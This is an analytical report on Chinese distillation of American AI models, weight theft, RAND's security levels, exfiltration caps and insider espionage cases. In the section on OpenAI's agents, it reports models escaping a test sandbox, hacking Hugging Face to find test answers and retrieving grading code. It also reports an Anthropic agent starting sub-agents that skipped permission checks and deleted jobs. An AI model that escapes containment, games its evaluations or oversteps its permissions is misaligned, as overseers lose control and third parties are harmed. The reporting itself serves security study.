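In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation" and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which quotes the submission, adds that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024.

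In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which the company does not sell in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
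| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the three companies, partly because other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

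The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In a passage that Asia Times quotes, he wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He said they still let foreign entities release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. CAISI found something similar that month, when DeepSeek's V4 did much better on the tests its developer had chosen than on CAISI's own. Kratsios promised to share information with companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, but he announced no penalties.

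The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the most sweeping accusation on 8 September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure was misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

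The advisory is unusually specific, so some of it can be checked, and part of the DeepSeek entry looks careless. The agencies list the American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean DeepSeek's later updates to both models, but the dates still don't fit the period they give. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't show that the campaigns didn't happen, but they suggest that the agencies put the lists together loosely, and that a model's presence on one is weak evidence of how much it contributed.

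"Awareness" is also a much weaker claim than direction. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

### The replies

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the advisory the next day, saying that China's AI development came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ministry also urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext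 to suppress Chinese firms. The Commerce Ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

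The companies have said very little. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted two days after the advisory that the ministry had not answered its specific claims and that, as far as anyone knew, none of the six firms had either. Moonshot is a partial exception, because in July, before the advisory, it denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation and credited its own innovations.

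That denial was a response to Kratsios, who had said that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Given those dates, Moonshot clearly could not have built K3 from Fable's answers. It could conceivably have added some at the end of training, though Lambert, who has no stake in Moonshot, also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers saw no evidence for the claim, but the agencies repeated it in September.

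### Is distillation the core of Chinese development?

A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

From Anthropic's February figures, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is 1% to 3% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, but developers use a rival model's answers mainly after pre-training, when they need much less data. Olmo 3's set of worked examples came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable, so MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to improve their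 models meaningfully. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and suspects that a small team ran them without much of the company knowing.

These are minimum figures, since they cover only the traffic that one American company caught. By September, Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, nearly seven times the February number, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

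A large volume of data can still make only a small difference to the finished model. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. It helps most when a developer has almost no capability in a field, such as the research-level physics problems on which American models are far ahead. The developer must then spend a long time generating and filtering more data and training the model on its own attempts. DeepSeek showed early on that a model can learn to reason without a teacher model. While developing R1, it trained a version from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, and the result was less efficient and a bit odd but could reason. The Zyphra essay adds that China has plenty of experts who could write worked examples, as American companies pay people to do, and that laboratories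 copy from models because it is far cheaper.

Both of these sceptics train their own models on other models' outputs, so they have some interest in playing the practice down. They also know from experience how much it helps, which the three agencies probably do not. Neither has measured the effect, and it seems that nobody else has done so publicly. Measuring it would require training the same model at full scale with and without a rival's answers, which only the accused companies could do. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

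The closest thing to a test began when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed that company's work too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

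If these accounts are right, the laboratories depended on American models to some extent, because going without them caused delays. But the accounts are anonymous and give no figure for the delay caused by the lack of distillation. Their figures concern chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and the new American rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model.

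The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the agencies make. Distillation saves Chinese laboratories time and money, some more than others, and is probably one of several reasons they have stayed within months of the frontier. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an investor's essay, predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with their own data. This seems more plausible than a collapse, and it fits Kratsios's own view of the distilled copies better than the advisory does.

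### What a state gets from it

The six companies are commercial, but Chinese military institutions distil too. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) widely use the technique. One paper describes work at PLA Unit 96941, which specialises in intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers could not regularly use an outside model on classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. That model can run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media.

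Both teachers were small or old models by 2026. A military unit that wants a narrow tool doesn't need the best teacher or many answers, so limits on high-volume use of the newest models would hardly affect it. The student also works without further contact with the American company, so closing the account stops new answers but doesn't disable the student or recover the answers already collected.

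It is less clear how much distillation helps with the abilities that worry governments most. If the teacher model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the student has no answer to learn from. But Anthropic says each of the three laboratories targeted coding, tool use or reasoning, and a model that is good at those has much of what it needs for hacking. The student's developer also decides whether to train it to refuse anything, and Anthropic argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 much weaker in cybersecurity than in mathematics, which would fit with dangerous skills transferring less well than general ones, though there could be other reasons.

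### Countermeasures

Companies start by trying to recognise distillation in their traffic. Anthropic says it has built classifiers that flag suspicious patterns of use and tools that spot accounts acting together. It has also tightened its checks on customers applying for access as students, security researchers or start-ups. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic also restricted customers' ability to alter earlier parts of a conversation in October, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

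The three agencies also recommend that companies subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. Companies will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, so innocent customers could get worse answers. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't affect legitimate users, and was still developing them in February.

Each company sees only its own part of a campaign, and Moonshot's turn to Google and Meta suggests that a laboratory can move to another supplier. Sharing information would help. American developers share some through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they worry that exchanging details with competitors could break antitrust law. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls for a formal assurance like the one that US antitrust authorities gave in 2014 for sharing information about cyberattacks. It says that most such sharing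 between AI developers is already lawful, but that cautious company lawyers are likely to hold it back without that assurance.

Sanctions are meant to reduce the incentive to copy. Just Security argues that technical defences alone won't stop copying, because a laboratory gains a lot from it and currently loses almost nothing if caught. It proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List first, then cutting them off from American cloud computing, and freezing their assets if they carry on. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would require the government to identify and publicly list the companies responsible, and would allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets.

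According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration did not go ahead, to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou reported in mid-October that no company had yet been added over distillation. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and the agencies accuse it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 since then.

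Sanctions would also hurt Americans. Cloud companies would have to screen more customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might have to rebuild them. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off access to those models, according to the *Global Times*. Lambert doubts that anyone can fully prevent distillation while companies sell access to their best models, and expects restrictions on chips to achieve far more. He notes that a company could keep its strongest model for its own products, but he doesn't expect any leading laboratory to stop selling access soon.

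## Stealing model weights

Making distillation harder also makes stealing the weights more attractive, because a thief who has them needs no account and can't be banned. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it expects attackers to have more reason to steal its weights as it checks customers more strictly and defends against distillation, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is.

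### What a thief would have

A state that steals a model's weights gets the model itself rather than an imitation, without the filters its developer runs alongside it. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but the company sells Fable to the public with extensive filters and lets only invited organisations use Mythos. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos.

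A thief might also get a model that no customer can buy. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, which it called "Model 2", and said it had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). At the time, OpenAI was holding back Astra because the company could not rule out that it had critical hacking abilities.

Running a stolen model is fairly easy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on the subject, identified only two requirements besides the weights. One is compute for inference, which RAND put at less than $5 per million tokens. The other is the model's architecture, or the layout of the network, which a thief might work out from the weights. A standard server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the weights of today's top open models. Frontier companies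 don't publish the size of their models, which may need several such servers.

### What would still be missing

Stolen weights do not show how the developer made them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A state could fine-tune the stolen model, or distil it into smaller ones with unlimited queries. But to build a better model, it would need the chips for a training run and would have to rediscover much of what the original developer knew.

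Stealing weights also gives the state only one version of a model. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that China's best released model was about eight months behind the American frontier, so a stolen copy of a released American model would stay ahead for roughly that long of what China could build itself. After that, the state would have to steal again or use a newer open-weight model. An unreleased model would keep its value for longer.

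### RAND's five security levels

To find out what it would take to protect weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, in nine categories, and left out any that had neither a real precedent nor strong support from the experts. The experts then scored how likely each of five grades of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company.

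RAND defined one security level for each grade of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
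| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 both concern theft by states, but they differ in how much priority the state gives the target. Leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but can give top priority to only a handful. SL4 would probably protect a model that is one of a hundred targets. If a government decided that a frontier model was among the most valuable things it could steal, only SL5 might be enough, and RAND claimed only that it could "plausibly" work.

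Eight of RAND's 38 attack methods are probably beyond any attacker below the state grades, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them. Strong defences in one category do not make up for weak ones in another. States also pay less per attack than the usual estimates suggest, because they can reuse tools they have already built. RAND therefore judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that SL5 was "currently not possible" for anyone.

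The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the levels meant to defend against states. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the strongest ones. The feasibility scores are also rough averages of opinion, since there is little public data on top-priority state operations.

The field has nevertheless adopted the scale as its common vocabulary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* aims to turn the scale's top level into a working standard, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, gives a first set of requirements. In July RAND extended its framework to algorithmic insights, with 44 methods of attack and a separate series of levels. Some insights are harder to protect than weights because a short conversation or a glance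 at a screen can reveal them.

### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. None has come to light in the year since.

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The weights of Meta's language model leaked online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked. Neither leak is known to have involved a government.

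In the April 2026 incident at Anthropic, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic stole access to several models, including Mythos Preview, by using a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that the contractors had not reached any weights. That finding is reassuring, though less reassuringly, the contractors had access for about two weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew.

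The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of how often states try. RAND noted that skilled intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft also has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence, at least about those companies. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, which they would not have needed to do if they had its weights. An intelligence service could still have a stolen model and withhold it from these companies, because a sudden improvement in their products would reveal the theft.

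American companies treat the threat as real. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the American intelligence services, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA.

### How well the companies are protected

Anthropic has been fairly open about what its security does not cover. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, with measures it described as protecting weights against non-state threats. That month it also amended a footnote to its policy, and according to its summary of the change, the standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. Its August 2026 risk report still excluded states with novel chains of zero-days (flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about), and added that no frontier developer meets the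 bar of defending against them.

Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. The 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy names RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) in its recommendations for all developers, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Outsiders place the leading companies at about SL3 or slightly lower. Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote the SL5 standard, gave a personal estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on parts of SL4. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).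 Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. An outside reviewer could easily misjudge whether a company is just above or just below SL3. The difference hardly matters for theft by a state, because SL3 is designed to stop criminals and corporate spies, and Anthropic says it cannot reliably stop the most capable states.

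In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and the company has been trying to catch up since. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features.

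Some gaps remained. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's automatic monitoring. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out only because the jobs had vanished. It believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record of what happened. An intruder who copied data would not have left such an obvious sign.

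### The escape of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment with limited network access, where the company was measuring how well they could hack. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a zero-day vulnerability, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to the test and found them in Hugging Face's production database.

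Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had done it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The independent evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in November.

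The incident bears on theft because the agents, without human help, got past a barrier meant to stop things from getting out. A spy inside the network would face the same sort of barrier. Nobody has reported that the agents reached any model weights, and a company would not keep its most sensitive files in a test environment.

In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already pointed to models with this hacking ability. Anthropic now counts its own models breaking out of its systems as a security risk alongside weight theft, and it also worries about other people using AI models to break in.

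### Cheaper attacks

The best measurement of what AI models can do against a defended network came on 1 December 2026, in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. For the tests, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Earlier exercises of this kind often had a deliberately planted weakness, but Zero Energy had none. Its builders had reviewed the design for security and hardened it against likely attackers. They worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, and took five months, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). AISI had expected the network to hold for some time.

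| Model | Completed runs | Runs that broke in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Several | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI put its median cost at $168, less than a skilled human tester would charge for a day's work. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

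The test was easier than a real theft would be. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The lack of defenders may be the most important difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the earlier of the two Astra models, the model averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52% at avoiding detection, against 51% for the older model. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though AISI's result may have made that finding out of date.

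These models are getting much better at breaking into systems, but perhaps not at avoiding detection, and a thief copying a terabyte of weights has to avoid detection until the copying is done. A state would also need a model that would help with the theft. OpenAI does not offer Astra to the public without safeguards, but Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking suggests that a model comparable to Astra could be freely available within months.

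### How a cap on outgoing data delays a theft

Model weights are unusual among secrets because they are so large. A spy can memorise a design or photograph a document, but a terabyte takes time to move. A company can make that time much longer by capping the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights. The sum is simple:

Time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

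For one terabyte, or a million megabytes, it gives these results:

| Outgoing data allowed, in megabytes per second | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 28 hours |
| 1 | 12 days |
| 0.1 | 116 days |

A model twice the size takes twice as long, and a compressed copy takes less time in proportion.

The cap is practical because a chatbot's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose one group of servers holds a copy of the model and writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers. At about four bytes per token, that is 40 kilobytes a second, so a cap of 50 kilobytes a second would not slow the service. Copying a terabyte of weights under that cap would take about 231 days, and customers would get no answers during that time. A thief who used only a tenth of the cap, so that customers noticed nothing, would need more than six years.

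The cap works less well across a whole company. A thousand such groups could together send 50 megabytes a second without exceeding their limits, enough to move a terabyte out in under six hours. The delay therefore depends on keeping the groups separate, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't get into the rest. Companies also have to move whole models between data centres to deploy them, and an attacker might exploit the exception to the cap that these transfers need.

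RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on outgoing bandwidth. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. RAND included them from SL4 upwards and wanted them enforced in hardware, because an attacker who has taken control of a computer can switch off a limit set in software. Anthropic lists bandwidth limits among ten controls in its August report, but it redacted the caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how firm its limit is.

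The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft. If a state's hackers can stay hidden for years, as RAND found they often do, 116 days may not be enough. A cap on outgoing traffic helps most when the company also monitors that traffic and can cut it off quickly. It doesn't stop a person who carries the weights out on a drive, with or without help from inside.

### Other defences and what they cost

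RAND's other main recommendations also reduce the ways to reach the weights. A company should keep few copies, all on monitored systems, and let staff use a model through software that never exposes the weights. Some of the experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access, though others called that unnecessary or impractical. Almost all the experts favoured confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

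Such measures slow research, which companies in a race are reluctant to accept. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should "frankly be required to". A legal requirement for all American developers would at least keep any of them from losing ground to the others by complying.

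The government would probably have to help as well as regulate. RAND expected SL5 to need support from the national security agencies, and Rosen wants them to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. Some SL5 measures could take years to put in place, while AISI's tests went from no successful break-ins with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with the next generation of models.

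## Recruiting insiders

A state that recruits someone from a frontier developer may get some files, but it mainly gains knowledge of how the company makes its models, which the weights reveal only in part. A cap on outgoing data can delay the theft of a terabyte of weights, but it can't stop employees from sharing what they remember.

### What an employee knows

RAND's July 2026 study sorts algorithmic insights into methods for training a model, methods for improving it afterwards, and methods for running it more cheaply or getting better answers from it. Together they reduce the compute a developer needs. RAND cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That works out to a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

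If a laboratory learned a rival's last eight months of unpublished methods, it could in principle train an equally good model with half the chips. The real saving would probably be smaller, because some of those methods would soon have become public and others suit only the company that devised them. Even so, such methods are especially useful to a country that is short of chips, as China is under the American export controls.

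Employees also know what didn't work. Final training runs use only a small part of a leading developer's research compute, so a recruit who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer the compute needed to repeat them. Recruits may also know the company's plans, which, like its failed experiments, are not contained in the model weights. Plans go out of date quickly, but they show a rival where the company is putting its effort.

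RAND considers some insights more valuable than any single model, because a developer can apply a better training method to every later model. Such a method is worth little to a state that lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, though that state might sell it to one that has them. Recruiting researchers therefore suits China better than North Korea or Iran, which would gain more from a finished model.

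### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training method is harder to protect because it exists in many places and many staff need it to do their jobs.

Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a compact idea, and participants in RAND's study said an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

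RAND consulted 20 experts, mostly around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, to judge the 44 attack methods on its list. The experts were most worried about human intelligence, which includes recruiting employees and drawing information out of them. They also worried about staff accidentally revealing information in conversation or at conferences. They judged several of the methods feasible even for amateurs, because these depend on the company's mistakes, not the attacker's skill. The ratings are the opinions of a small group, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

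RAND then described five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each building on the matching level for weights and on the insight level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections added | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Detection of intruders on important computers | Very little |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing within the teams that need to know, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Little |
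| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee | Formal compartments, labelled documents, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | About 100 people with a year and up to $10 million, backed by a state | Two people required for access to the most sensitive insights, technical barriers between compartments, limits on travel and remote work | Severe |
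| ISL5 | About 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion, backed by a leading state | Isolated sites, cleared staff, nobody in more than one top compartment, possibly living quarters on site | Security takes priority even when work stops |

RAND thinks companies could probably start on the first three levels now. The top two might need government help, and some of the measures in them would take years to prepare. RAND leaves each company to decide which level each insight needs, since some insights do more good if everyone has them.

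The experts agreed about basic security and the importance of compartments, but not about physical protection. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states. The arrest at OpenAI in October 2026, over a hidden microphone, has since weakened the doubters' case.

### The case of Linwei Ding

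The best-documented insider case in AI concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together and a custom network card. The charges concerned the hardware and software used to train models, not model weights.

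Less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which circulated a document promising to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Google did not know about his ties to either company.

The Wire China's account of the trial describes how Google missed the theft. Security staff first questioned Ding in December 2023, after he had uploaded another 66 files. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted the material, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, seeking funding for his company. His laptop was connecting from there while his office badge appeared to be in use in California, but nobody at Google had noticed the mismatch. Google's software was recording about six million uploads and downloads a day.

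Google discovered the earlier uploads only at the end of December, 19 months after they began, when someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, and quoted an FBI official who said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government". On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, while theft of trade secrets does not, as The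 Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains.

Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme and his plans to sell to state-controlled bodies. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's Chinese colleagues were part of the government or that he meant to give it trade secrets. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone. His lawyers said the files were personal notes, and a defence expert witness doubted that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

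On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The State Department has since sanctioned Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus, the Chinese investment firm that backed it, and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department accused the five of taking part in or supporting a significant theft for profit. At the trial, however, prosecutors had portrayed MiraclePlus as one of the parties Ding deceived, alleging that he gave it a false reference.

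Ding's case shows that an employee can take a great deal from a company with good security and go undetected for more than a year. It is much less informative about spies. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and Google caught Ding because he advertised his expertise on a stage, which an intelligence service would not have let its agent do.

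### Cases in 2026

Two further prosecutions began in 2026. Neither has established that a state received anything.

| Accused | What prosecutors allege | State or competitor | Position when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, formerly of Google | Took designs for AI chips and data centres | His own Chinese start-up; the judge found no proof of intent to help the state | Convicted of theft, appealing |
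| Three engineers who worked at Google and other technology companies | Took files on processor security and opened some in Iran | Files reached other employers' devices; no charge names a state recipient | Indicted in February 2026 |
| An engineer at OpenAI | Hid a recording device in a conference room | Not known | Charged in October 2026 |

The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the first of these, which involves two sisters and the husband of one of them. Google's security systems detected one sister's activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. Prosecutors say that she then signed a false statement, much as Ding later did, and that she and her husband continued to collect confidential material for months. The couple allegedly opened some of it during a trip to Iran that December.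 The secrets concerned mobile processors and cryptography, not AI models, and the trip does not show that Iran's government wanted the files. The three are presumed innocent.

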